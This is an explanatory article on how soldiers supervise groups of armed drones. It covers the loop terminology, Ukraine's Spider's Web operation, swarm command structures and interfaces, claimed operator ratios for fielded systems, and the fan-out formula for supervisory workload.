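# Soldiers as supervisors and subordinates of lethal drone swarms

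## From aircrew to supervisors of many drones

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons but no crew. People on the ground operate it, and for a long time each drone in flight needed at least one dedicated person to fly it. Software is now reducing that need, because one soldier can direct several drones at once if they can navigate on their own and divide the work among themselves. A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another without a separate human command for each.

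The person in charge of a swarm sets goals and limits for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed, instead of steering it as a pilot would. Engineers call this supervisory control. With lethal drones, the details of the job determine how far a human still chooses what they hit.

### One mission, three kinds of crew

When an air force sends a crewed aircraft to find and destroy an enemy vehicle, the people who search for the vehicle, decide to attack it and release the weapon are all aboard, and they need no radio link to fire. Paul Scharre's *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) divides piloting into physically working the flight controls and command, which means responsibility for the mission, for keeping clear of other aircraft and for deciding where to go. People had little reason to distinguish the two in a crewed aircraft because the pilot did both at once.

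The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) notes that an aircraft without people on board needs no life support, can stay up longer and manoeuvre harder than a human body allows, and can enter defended airspace without putting a crew at risk.

The crews of the Predator and the larger Reaper, two American armed drones, work on the ground. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, current as of January 2025, lists a basic crew of two. A qualified pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission. An enlisted sensor operator runs the cameras and radar and guides the weapons. The two sit side by side in a trailer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rise of the Reaper*. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* adds a mission coordinator "when required". The Air Force created this third post because crews had to piece together more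 and more information from other sources.

In the search for the vehicle, a separate team near the area of operations handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link. The crew in the United States then takes over by satellite. The pilot can fly by hand, monitor a partly automatic flight or leave the aircraft on a pre-programmed route. The sensor operator searches the ground with the cameras. If the crew attacks, a laser on the aircraft marks the vehicle for a laser-guided missile. Two people, often more, spend the whole flight on one aircraft. Remote control moved the crew out of range of the enemy's air defences but left the number of people per aircraft about the same.

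The Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, shows part of the next step toward supervising many drones. Scharre contrasts it with the Predator and Reaper, which pilots fly by stick and rudder. He writes that the Global Hawk largely flies itself while a person directs it with keyboard and mouse. Because that person commands the aircraft without steering it, nothing in the work itself limits them to one aircraft.

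With a swarm, one person gives orders to a group of drones. The Ukrainian system Pasika, one of several now in use, is an example. Its drones fly themselves to an area the operator has set and circle there in radio contact with one another, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), an Economist article in The Straits Times. They strike when the operator tells them to attack targets he or she has identified.

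Some definitions of "swarm" are looser. In 2009, Air Force planners defined swarming as one pilot directing the actions of many aircraft. This definition describes staffing, so it would cover a pilot watching four drones that fly on autopilot and have no contact with one another. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, set a minimum of three unmanned platforms under one command with a shared objective. They also include a coordination algorithm among the parts of a complete swarm. This software turns the shared objective into actions for the members, and without some such coordination, even a large group of drones is not a swarm.

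### If the human does nothing

Military writers describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle of observing a situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are easy to confuse, but you can tell them apart by asking what happens if the human does nothing.

A human is in the loop if the system cannot take a given step until a person approves it, so no strike happens if the operator is distracted or unconvinced. A human is on the loop if the step goes ahead without approval but a person is watching and could change or stop it, so doing nothing has the same effect as consenting. A human is out of the loop if the step goes ahead and no person approves it or can stop it.

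Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich draw the same line between "in" and "on" the loop, then divide "on the loop" by timing. A supervisor may watch constantly and intervene in real time, review the system periodically or after it has acted, or set constraints before it begins. Someone who reads the record an hour after a strike can change only later attacks. Someone who only set the boundaries of the search area beforehand has similarly little power over the strike once the drones have left. By the do-nothing test, only a supervisor with a working real-time veto is on the loop for that particular strike.

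An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person can still be on the loop of such a system. Jeffrey Caton notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (U.S. Army War College, 2015) that the American military's directive treats "human-supervised" weapons as one category of autonomous weapon. The term is also distinct from "swarm". Pasika's drones coordinate with one another but wait for an operator's order to strike, while a single missile that picks its own target is autonomous without being part of a swarm.

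The test has to be applied to each step of a mission separately, because the answer can differ between steps. Caton reports the Defense Department's rule that an aircraft cannot be both remotely controlled and autonomous. He finds this too coarse, because an operator may steer a camera by hand while the autopilot flies the aircraft, and different subsystems may run in different modes during different parts of a flight. The table applies the test to the three steps that matter most here: navigation, the choice of target and the attack. It assumes that the radio link works.

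| Mission | Navigation | Choice of target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper on a pre-programmed route | The aircraft keeps flying: on the loop | The crew has no target: in the loop | No weapon leaves the aircraft: in the loop |
| Pasika drones | They fly to the area and circle: on the loop | The drones have no target: in the loop | The drones go on circling: in the loop |
| Autonomous weapon system with a supervisor | The weapon keeps flying: on the loop | Software selects one: on the loop | The attack goes ahead: on the loop |

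People who disagree about whether a drone "is autonomous" are often talking about different functions. Navigation is the most automated, and automating it alarms people least. Letting the drone choose its target is a far larger step, even if the airframe and autopilot stay the same.

### The airbase attack of 1 June 2025

Ukraine's best-known drone operation shows why using many drones should be distinguished from swarming. On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked several Russian airbases in an operation known as Spider's Web. According to Lawfare, the Ukrainians had built dummy wooden houses with drone carriers inside the roofs and moved them to within a few kilometres of the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. The SBU claimed hits on 41 aircraft, but independent assessments had identified only about a dozen when Lawfare published its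 account.

In an address on the website of the President of Ukraine, Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". Burak Oktenli, in an article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, gives roughly 100 drones and, reportedly, one pilot for each. He calls the operation a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy. It took a year and a half of planning and many people acting at once. If the figures are right, each pilot had one aircraft, as a Reaper pilot does, and sending twice as many drones would have taken about twice as many pilots. A swarm is meant to let the number of drones grow without a matching increase in pilots.

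Software helped fly the drones in Operation Spider's Web. Winberg writes in *We have the technology* that videos and details released by the SBU indicated that the drones followed pre-planned routes with the help of satellite navigation and that pilots steered them onto their targets. Before that release, some people on social media had credited the success to artificial intelligence. Janes similarly concludes that the drones flew automatically between waypoints and that pilots then probably controlled the approach manually. ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, kept the drones on their paths when pilots briefly lost the signal, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

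Two details fit less neatly. Chatham House also mentions reports that the Ukrainians had used AI to program the drones to hit the aircraft's weak spots, using museum examples of the old Russian planes as training data. Janes quotes an SBU statement that some drones lost their signal in flight and switched to using artificial intelligence to carry out the mission along a planned route. Neither detail makes the operation a swarm, since neither involves drones adjusting to one another, but both are relevant to the do-nothing test. A pilot who has lost the signal cannot stop the drone and is out of the loop until the signal returns. If any drone hit an aircraft without regaining its link, no human could have stopped that attack, although humans had chosen the airbase and the type of target well before take-off. Otherwise, the evidence favours Winberg's reading that the drones navigated automatically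 and a person guided the final approach.

### Why armed forces want to change the ratio

An army that wants many more drones in the air soon runs into its first constraint, a shortage of crews. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it flies a pre-programmed path. The Air Force's planners pointed out in 2009 that a large drone might spend several hours a day flying between its base and its mission area, with a crew attending to it throughout, and that keeping one position under constant watch could tie up two aircraft. Much of this flying was routine, and existing automation could already handle it.

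Jamming is a separate pressure, and a severe one in Ukraine. A remotely flown aircraft depends on a radio link to its pilot and usually on satellite signals to know where it is, and an enemy can drown out both. The 2009 plan noted the weakness of satellite navigation signals and acknowledged that no network can guarantee that a message arrives. One remedy is to have the drone do more of the work itself. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that works out its position by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. It can then turn for home or carry on through the jammed area until satellite navigation returns. While a drone needs no steering, its operator can attend to others, so this remedy also helps one person supervise more drones.

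A supervisor's order to stop also needs a link. Better onboard navigation keeps a drone flying through jamming, but nobody can call it back while the link is down. Whether a human remains in the loop for the attack then depends on how the designers set the drone to behave without a signal. If it holds fire until contact returns, a person still decides. If it continues to the target, jamming has moved the person from on the loop to out of the loop, though nobody on the operator's side may have chosen that at the time.

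Speed is another reason to have people supervise drones rather than fly them. The Air Force's planners expected that by 2047 machines would complete the cycle of observing, deciding and acting in millionths or billionths of a second, and they wanted that pace partly because they expected adversaries to automate as well. No person can approve individual decisions that quickly. In Ukraine the need for speed has so far been more modest. An operator in the National Guard told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones to stop. This is one user's account, and the article gives no figures to support it, but it is plausible because a person who must fly each drone to its target in turn may not have time to use them all.

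The wish to protect crews explains the move to remote control better than it explains swarms, because a Reaper crew in the United States is already far from the fighting. Having each operator supervise more drones would mainly protect people who must work close to the front, where fewer operators would mean fewer people at risk. Scharre argues that armies will still need people forward in the battle area, particularly for command when long-range communications fail.

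### The forecast of 2009

U.S. Air Force leaders approved a flight plan for unmanned aircraft systems (UAS) on 23 June 2009, according to *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). In the plan's passage on the path to autonomy, Air Force planners wrote: "Increasingly humans will no longer be “in the loop” but rather “on the loop”". People would monitor the execution of "certain decisions", a qualification that can easily be lost when the line is quoted. Elsewhere the planners used "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control, but the two terms are better kept apart, since a supervisor who never touches the controls may still have to approve every strike.

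The planners wrote that before machines could make lethal decisions, political and military leaders had to settle legal and ethical questions about whether this was appropriate at all, in which circumstances, who would answer for mistakes, and what limits to impose. They wanted that debate soon, so that policy would guide the technology rather than trail behind it. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy by type of mission and sometimes by phase, and the people monitoring the system would keep the power to override it instantly. The forecast therefore put humans on the loop, with a veto, even though the planners labelled the last stage, from 2025 to 2047, "full autonomy".

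As a first step, the planners wanted to improve multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot handles several drones. Predator and Reaper crews had already flown thousands of combat hours this way. With better software and displays, one pilot and four sensor operators would control up to four aircraft in undemanding conditions. That would take five people instead of the eight needed for four separate two-person crews. Swarms under a single pilot would come later. The planners also expected one person to be able to control more drones if they were small, because small drones have simpler flights and missions that are easier to automate.

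The plan has proved mostly right about the direction of change and about small drones, but it was too hopeful about the aircraft the Air Force already had. In 2015 Scharre wrote that one person could technically command several aircraft, but that the cultural presumption of one person per aircraft was holding this back. In January 2025 the official crew of a Reaper was still a pilot and a sensor operator. Swarms have meanwhile been used in combat elsewhere. According to The Straits Times, the Israel Defense Forces used the first one in Gaza in 2021, to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. In September 2025 the Ukrainian firm Swarmer had its first reported success with a group of three drones, one scout and two bombers, under a single operator.

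## How one order becomes the actions of many drones

An operator who commands a group of drones from one console gives far fewer instructions than a room full of pilots would. Software determines which drone goes where, what path it takes and what happens if one drops out. The design of this software varies widely, and it affects how well the operator can predict what the drones will do and how much he or she can still change.

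### From a goal to a set of flight plans

Suppose a rescue team with three drones is looking for a missing hiker. The supervisor marks a wood, a lake shore and a hillside on a map and orders the swarm to search all three. The supervisor also sets limits, such as keeping away from a nearby village and turning back when batteries run low. Software then works out most of the rest.

The software first divides the goal into tasks that a single drone can do. That is easy here because each area is one task, but it would have to divide a large forest into zones first. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) points out that several drones cover several times as much ground as one only if their paths barely overlap. Next, the software assigns the tasks, for which it needs to know how long each drone would take to reach each area. The table gives these times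 in minutes.

| | Wood | Lake shore | Hillside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Drone 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

There are six ways to pair three drones with three areas. The plan with the least total flying time sends drone 1 to the lake shore, drone 2 to the wood and drone 3 to the hillside, which takes 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 minutes. The other five plans take between 14 and 23 minutes. Drone 1 could reach the wood in two minutes, but drone 2 would then have to fly seven or eight minutes to one of the other areas. A person could work this out by hand, but ten drones and ten areas allow 3,628,800 plans, so for larger groups engineers use methods that find the best plan, or a good one, without trying them all.

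Each drone then flies its route, keeps its distance from the others and reports its position, its battery level and the ground it has searched. The supervisor or the software uses these reports to correct the plan.

Now suppose that drone 2 fails at take-off. The software puts the wood back on the list of open tasks and calculates again with two drones. One of them has to visit two areas, so the software also counts the flight times between areas: six minutes from the wood to the lake shore, seven from the lake shore to the hillside and eight from the wood to the hillside. The shortest plan sends drone 1 to the wood and then to the lake shore (2 + 6 = 8 minutes), while drone 3 flies to the hillside as before (4 minutes), for a total of 12 minutes. The supervisor has not given a new order, because "search all three areas" still applies.

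The new plan minimises total flying time, as the software's designers specified, but if each search takes ten minutes, a drone now reaches the lake shore after 18 minutes instead of four. A supervisor who thought the hiker was probably by the lake would want drone 1 to go there first, which would add only two minutes of flying. The software could not take the hiker's likely location into account because nobody had entered it, so the supervisor would have to notice the change and correct it.

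Nemyx, military swarming software made by the American company Auterion, reassigns work in the same way. According to The Straits Times, Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, told The Economist that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. In that case, the operator has chosen the target but not the drone that hits it.

Reports sometimes reach a drone operator only after the flight, when they can help correct the next mission but not the current one. In September 2025 the software companies Helsing and Systematic announced that they were linking Helsing's Altra software to a command system used by armies. Janes quotes them as saying that one operator usually works with one drone and reviews the images after the mission to find out what happened. The companies estimated that the combined system could be ten times faster.

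### Where the planning happens

In the hiker example, a single computer held the whole table. Many swarms do not work this way. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) describes four command structures, which differ in where the planning takes place.

Under central control, one planner sends each drone its own task. The supervisor can inspect the plan before the drones leave, get all the reports in one place and redirect a single drone. Verbruggen writes that centralised groups are better at finding a good-enough solution quickly and that their behaviour is easier to plan in advance. But they need a lot of computing, distribute orders slowly and are vulnerable to the loss of the planner. Many robotics researchers would call such a group a multi-robot system and reserve the word "swarm" for groups without a central planner.

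*Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* argues for central control where mistakes have serious consequences. It compares command structures on efficiency, fault tolerance, predictability, adaptability and how well they accommodate human command, and ranks central control first on all of them. The ranking assumes that the swarm has backup command nodes and a mesh network, in which drones relay one another's messages. Backup nodes are a good safeguard against losing the planner, but they don't help a drone that jamming has cut off from the operator and every other drone. That drone has only the last task it received.

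Leader drones add a layer between the planner and the other drones. With nine drones in three groups, the supervisor might assign an area to each of the three leaders, and software on each leader would divide that area among the leader and its two followers. The supervisor can predict where a group will go, but is less sure where a particular follower will be. Reports that travel through a leader take longer, so the supervisor's screen can be out of date. One order to a leader moves its whole group, but the supervisor may have no direct way to correct a single follower. The group also needs a procedure for replacing its leader if the leader crashes.

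Drones can also settle the plan among themselves by voting or by auction. In a simple auction for the hiker search, each drone sends the others its travel time to an area as a bid, and the lowest bid wins the area. If the wood comes up first, drone 1 wins it with a bid of two minutes. Drone 3 then wins the lake shore, and drone 2 has to take the hillside. This plan takes 14 minutes, three more than the best one. If the lake shore had come up first, the same auction would have produced the 11-minute plan. The supervisor can expect some drone to search each area but cannot easily predict which one, and a detail as small as the order of the auction can change the assignment.

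When drones plan by consensus, the loss of any one drone does not stop the planning. But according to Verbruggen, supervisors cannot readily perceive the exchanges between drones while a consensus is forming, so they struggle to judge how far the swarm has got. They can influence the outcome by changing settings, including a drone's "personality", meaning how it votes.

The fourth structure has no plan. Each drone follows simple rules about what is near it, and their combined actions produce the group's behaviour, as in a flock of birds. Engineers call this emergence. For the hiker search, the rule might be to fly to the nearest area and move on if another drone is already there. Drones 1 and 2 would both fly to the wood. Drone 2 would arrive a minute after drone 1, move on and reach the lake shore after nine minutes. The three drones would spend 15 minutes flying in total and still search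 every area, although none of them had the table.

The Russian V2U attack drone combines a fixed order with a local rule of this kind. The Straits Times reports that each drone's wing colour determines which target it attacks. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn, taking the drones behind it along. One blocked camera view could therefore change several attacks, and the operator would have no central plan to compare them with.

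An emergent swarm is the hardest kind for a supervisor to predict. Engineers can check that each drone follows its rules, but Verbruggen explains that this does not verify what the group will do. Designers often find suitable rules by trial and error, mostly in simulations or laboratories without the wind and radio noise that disrupt a real swarm. Seeing the drones' positions does not help the supervisor much either, because they do not always show how well the group is performing. The supervisor can change the swarm's behaviour by altering its rules or settings and waiting for the effect to spread. Some researchers Verbruggen cites think it might even be difficult to abort a mission once the swarm starts behaving dangerously.

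A swarm also needs time to rearrange itself after a command, and another command in the meantime can make things worse. Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken up, which repeated orders to regroup may scatter further. The operator would do better to wait, but most people's instinct is to act when something is going wrong. She concludes that swarms may not suit tasks that require constant control or time-critical decisions, and that many military tasks are of this kind.

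In her 2019 paper, she thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away, but small groups of drones have reached combat much sooner. The Ukrainian groups leave the choice of target to an operator, and their makers do not describe them as large emergent swarms, so their use is little evidence for or against her main worry. The choice of structure also affects who can later be held responsible, since investigators can examine a central plan more easily than thousands of small reactions between drones.

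### Routes, manoeuvres, maps and words

The way a supervisor gives the order is a separate choice from the command structure. The most detailed way is to draw a route for each drone. The supervisor then knows where every drone should be and can spot one that strays. But each added drone means another route to draw, and possibly to redraw if the situation changes.

In a 2017 interview, *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017), Scharre says that a person who directs individual vehicles can handle only a single-digit number of them, just as a fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not 20. If the person instead gives one task to the whole swarm, he thinks its size is "basically limitless", because the order is the same for 50 drones as for 1,000.

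A supervisor may need only one click to send out 1,000 drones, but keeping track of them afterwards is harder, and the supervisor may have no idea which ones are in trouble. Verbruggen argues that keeping track becomes more difficult with every added drone, because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially. Experiments are needed to find out how many drones a person can really supervise.

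Pre-set group manoeuvres are a compromise between drawing every route and giving a single broad task. The operator might pick a manoeuvre such as "search in parallel lines" and say where it should happen. People can test a manoeuvre beforehand and learn what it looks like, which makes the result easier to predict. The U.S. Naval Postgraduate School was developing "playbooks" of these predefined tactics when Verbruggen wrote, and she expected them to become the most common way to control swarms on the battlefield. She objects, however, that a playbook reflects what its designers intended rather than what the operator wants, and leaves little room to change course during a mission. If no play fits the situation, the operator has to choose the closest one.

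The operator can set a goal by marking an area on a map and leaving the drones' movements to software, as in the hiker search. This is quick, and easy to check because the marked area stays on the screen. But a marked area gives the drones a place to work and very little guidance on how to do it, so the operator has to set priorities and limits separately.

Operators may also state their intent in speech or writing. The engineering magazine Uncrewed Systems reports that developers use large language models, AI that interprets and produces text, to make it easier for an operator to tell a large group of drones what to do. This method needs the least training but leaves the most room for misunderstanding. "Search the wood first" could mean that all three drones should go to the wood, or that one should go there before the others take off. The software has to turn one of these readings into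 tasks, and the operator can catch a mistake only if the interface shows that reading before the drones act.

One program can interpret an order while another controls the drones. Uncrewed Systems contrasts rule-based control, which gives the same result each time, with AI control, which may not. Under AI control, the autopilot must be able to bypass the mission computer when something goes wrong. A designer could therefore let the operator give orders in their own words, show the interpreted order on a map for the operator to check, and then pass it to rule-based software that controls the drones.

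### Piloting a leader or painting a map

Saffre and colleagues used simulations to study two ways of steering a swarm. In direct control, the operator pilots one drone and the others arrange themselves around it. In indirect control, the operator sets a longer-term goal and the drones organise the work without further orders.

The simulation of direct control used 37 drones. A person would pilot one as the leader, while the other 36 moved on their own, each responding to the leader and to its two nearest neighbours. A drone closer than the chosen distance pushed the follower away, and one further off pulled it closer. Besides steering the leader, the operator could set the distance between drones, their target speed and their acceleration, and each setting applied to all the drones.

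The researchers started the drones at random positions within a square kilometre and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of three acceleration settings. At the two higher settings, the drones reliably formed a nearly regular hexagonal grid with the leader in the middle. An operator could use this grid to cover an area evenly and change the size of that area with the distance setting alone. At the lowest setting, the outer drones formed a loose cloud instead of a grid, although the operator's order was still to keep 50 metres apart.

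In a simple example, two drones start 100 metres apart, fly towards each other at 10 metres per second and begin to brake when they are 50 metres apart. They cannot stop immediately, so they overshoot, back away and overshoot again. With an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the distance between them swings between 40 and 60 metres. With half that acceleration, they take longer to brake and the distance swings between 30 and 70 metres. An operator who chooses gentler acceleration to calm the swarm might therefore make the swings larger. Braking earlier would solve the problem for two drones, but Saffre and colleagues consider the calculation almost impossible for dozens of drones that all affect one another's movement.

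Setting a high speed and low acceleration made drones circle the group on complicated paths. The researchers suggest that this pattern could be useful for escorting something and scouting the routes an attacker might take. The operator could switch between this pattern and the grid by changing the settings, without planning individual paths. In an early version, some drones split off into unwanted, isolated clusters, so the researchers made every drone respond to the leader. Clusters still formed after that, but they usually broke up.

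Their example of indirect control was long-term surveillance, such as protecting a wilderness from poachers. The simulated drones shared a digital map on which a value rose wherever no drone had been for a while. A drone leaving its base flew towards the higher values and reset them as it passed. The operator could add or remove areas with a brush, as in a drawing program, or put a large value in one spot to attract drones. The researchers call this spot a "honeypot" and treat it as the indirect equivalent of ordering drones to "go there".

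This order is weaker than it sounds, because the honeypot makes a visit more likely but does not determine which drone will come or when. That matters little for a patrol lasting days, but it would matter a great deal to someone who needed a camera over a particular road within two minutes.

Saffre and colleagues conclude that direct control suits short periods, roughly one battery life, and indirect control suits goals that take hours or days. They recommend combining the two. Direct control may also help the operator follow what the swarm is doing. Indirect control reduces the operator's workload, but how to keep the operator informed remains unresolved. Designers would also have to work out how to switch between the two mid-mission.

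The simulations support the claims about movement better than those about people, because the researchers measured where the simulated drones went but not how well operators supervised them. They also assumed that every drone constantly broadcast its position and could reliably reach all the others. An enemy with a jammer would try to disrupt that communication first. The researchers described their rules for the drones as ad hoc and presented the interface as an illustration.

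### What operators do in systems now in use or on trial

Companies and governments often advertise a swarm by the number of drones one person can command. The table lists the number claimed for several systems and who made each claim. A customer's claim is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's, but a customer that has invested in a system is not neutral either.

| System | Drones under one operator | Who gives the number | Outside confirmation |
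|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Several, with no exact figure | Company | A soldier has described its use in combat |
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | 3 in combat; up to 25 in tests | Press report for the 3; company for the 25 | None for the 25 |
| Lasar's Group (Ukraine) | 5 | Press report | None found |
| Nemyx live-munition test (United States) | 3 | Company | The Pentagon released a video |
| Hivemind for LUCAS (United States) | 10 or more, planned | Trade press, on a company's plan | A Pentagon official has confirmed only a first step |
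| Supercam group (Russia) | Up to 10 | State media and a state company | None found |
| Atlas (China) | Up to 96 | State media | None found |

In *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a November 2025 Forbes article reposted by BitcoinEthereumNews, the founders of Sine Engineering explain how the company's Pasika system works. The operator sends drones to zones chosen on a map, launching them together or one after another, and software keeps them out of one another's way. Once they arrive, the operator can switch between their video feeds, take control of any one of them and pick targets.

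One founder, Andriy Chulyk, calls Pasika "a human-centered coordination layer", and both founders insist that it is not an autonomous swarm. The operator does make most of the decisions about which drone does what. The other founder, Andriy Zvirko, says that Pasika makes operations three to five times more efficient, but he does not explain how the company measured this. Users so far fly only small numbers of drones, and the "dozens" that Chulyk mentions are still planned.

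Swarmer's operator has a narrower job. In the company's group of three drones, the operator used the scout to find a target and the two bombers then engaged it automatically, according to The Straits Times. One person could therefore concentrate on one drone's view while software controlled the bombers' movements. Swarmer says it has run tests with up to 25 drones, but this does not show that it can use that many in battle. Some Ukrainian analysts quoted in the same article thought in March 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because the networks that carry data between drones are hard to extend.

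A more recent Ukrainian example involves larger aircraft than a scout and its companions. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that the unit Lasar's Group puts a raid by five bombers under one operator to save manpower.

The American test with live munitions took place at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026. By the company's own account (Auterion, 2026), one operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three separate targets at the same time. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes. Nemyx handled navigation, kept the drones in formation and out of one another's way, and guided them to their targets. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, compares the operator to a mission commander and adds that each drone would continue its task even if it completely lost contact with the operator.

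Accounts differ on who carried out the test. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* says members of the armed forces did. Auterion says only that they observed it, and BitcoinEthereumNews' *Pentagon's Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment* also says the company carried it out. Auterion's version is more believable, since a company selling to soldiers would gladly have said that soldiers ran the test. The Pentagon's video supports the claim that one operator hit three targets with three drones. It cannot show how the system would cope with an enemy trying to jam it, although Auterion describes the conditions as "contested".

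Auterion writes that soldiers with no piloting experience flew coordinated groups of drones from a single device after two hours of training, during a military exercise at JPMRC, a U.S. Army training centre for the Pacific region. It says that in one simulated attack, an operator designated four light vehicles and the drones needed no further input. If this is accurate, the software handled the flying that pilots normally spend months learning. The company does not say how well the soldiers coped when a drone did something unexpected.

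Nemyx also coordinated ten drones from three manufacturers at a demonstration in Munich in December 2025. The demonstration is evidence that different drones can work together, but it does not show how many one person can command, because DroneXL (2025) mentions human "operators" in the plural without giving their number.

LUCAS is a cheap American one-way attack drone. U.S. Central Command has used it in combat against Iran, but the swarming software came later, so those strikes do not show that one person can direct a group of them. On 19 May 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Pentagon's research and engineering office had selected its Hivemind software for the drone. In a demonstration planned for the autumn, a single operator would command a swarm, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* puts at ten or more drones. HuffPost Greece,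 citing the defence site The War Zone, reports that the operator will control a leader drone and the others will follow it.

Shield AI writes that "humans remain in control of strike decisions" while software manages navigation, coordination and execution. In the next paragraph, it describes drones that can "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". The two statements are compatible if the second covers only flying and coordination. However, the company does not explain when the operator would approve a strike, or whether one approval would cover one drone or all ten.

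DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) reports that Shield AI did not give a date for the demonstration and declined to say whether the selection was part of an existing contract. The Pentagon office did not answer questions from Breaking Defense (2026) about the timetable. The government has confirmed little. A Pentagon official said it had taken "the initial step to integrate and assess Hivemind on LUCAS", according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI's AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*.

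Norway has also bought swarm drones, and its defence research establishment, FFI, announced their delivery to the army in *The Army has received its first swarm drones*. An official named Solem expected "more eyes and more effectors per operator" and was eager to test the system. It is not yet known how many drones each operator will command.

The Russian claim comes from the state corporation Rostec. Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026) describes a system in which one operator controls up to ten Supercam drones. The first drone to detect a target sends the information to the others, and they then strike together. According to the developers, onboard software can also set the order of attack and choose which drone will assess the damage, without the operator. If so, software would assign tasks and handle part of the report on how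 they went, and the operator would have less chance to catch an error in either.

Atlas has the highest claimed number of drones per operator and the least evidence to support it. The claims come from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which showed the system on 25 March 2026. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, one person can command up to 96 drones from a single vehicle, with two launchers carrying 48 drones each. In the footage, the system reportedly scouted an area with three similar-looking targets, identified the command vehicle among them, launched drones and hit the targets. It is unclear what the operator did besides start the process, or whether the operator had to approve the attack. The figure of 96 is the command vehicle's stated capacity and does not show that one person has supervised 96 drones in flight. SlashGear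 notes that nobody has independently verified any of these claims.

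## How many drones one person can supervise

The number of drones one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each drone can operate without help and how much of the person's time it takes when it needs help. A formula based on these two quantities gives a quick estimate. It works reasonably well for drones that an operator supervises one by one, but badly for a swarm that takes orders as a group. The best evidence on large swarms comes from American field trials in 2021, in which one person at a time directed about 100 robots. Experiments published in 2026 add detail on how fleet size affects a supervisor's attention.

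### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the estimated number of robots one person can control at once. Researchers calculate it from interaction time, which is how long a person must spend on one drone before turning to the next, and neglect time, which is how long a drone can work acceptably without human attention.

Suppose that each drone can fly for 100 seconds without attention and then needs its operator for 20 seconds. The operator deals with the first drone, which then needs nothing for 100 seconds. In that time the operator can deal with 100 ÷ 20 = 5 other drones, one after another, and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again. The operator can therefore manage five drones plus the first, or six in all:

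Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Six is a best case, because six drones at 20 seconds each take up all of the operator's time in every 120-second cycle. The drones would also have to need help at different times. In practice, two might lose their satellite signal at once, and one would have to wait. A drone may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong with it.

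Later models by Mary Cummings and colleagues add this waiting to the interaction time. If each interaction involves 20 seconds of waiting, each drone takes up 40 seconds instead of 20. The result is 100 ÷ 40 + 1 = 3.5, so the waiting alone halves the number of drones the operator can manage, to three.

The result also depends on what counts as working "acceptably". Class slides from Rose-Hulman (2023), an American engineering college, define neglect time as ending when a unit's errors pass a set threshold. An armed drone near a village should have a much lower threshold than a drone photographing a wall, so its neglect time is shorter and one person can supervise fewer of them. The slides also include the time an operator takes to decide which unit to help next, which the simple formula leaves out.

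The formula can't estimate a limit for a swarm that takes orders as a group, because its result grows with the size of the swarm. If marking a search area takes the operator 20 seconds and the swarm can then work alone for 100 seconds, an operator with 10 drones spends two seconds per drone, and the formula gives 100 ÷ 2 + 1 = 51 drones. With 100 drones, the operator spends a fifth of a second on each, and the formula gives 501. Whatever the swarm's size, the result is about five times as large. It is also hard to give each drone its own neglect time when the drones react to one another, because a fault in one can change what several others do.

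Designers of swarm interfaces often aim for "scale invariance", according to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026). They hide the individual drones so that the operator's job stays the same whatever the size of the swarm. But operators often still need to look at single drones, for instance to diagnose a fault. They are then handling drones one at a time, and the ordinary formula becomes relevant again. Hunt and colleagues think it is impractical to name one manageable swarm size, because fan-out varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

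### Measuring workload and awareness

A person can keep up with the work of supervising a fleet and still have a poor idea of what the drones are doing, so researchers try to measure workload and situation awareness separately. Both were already central concerns in 2014, when Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reviewed research on controlling several robots.

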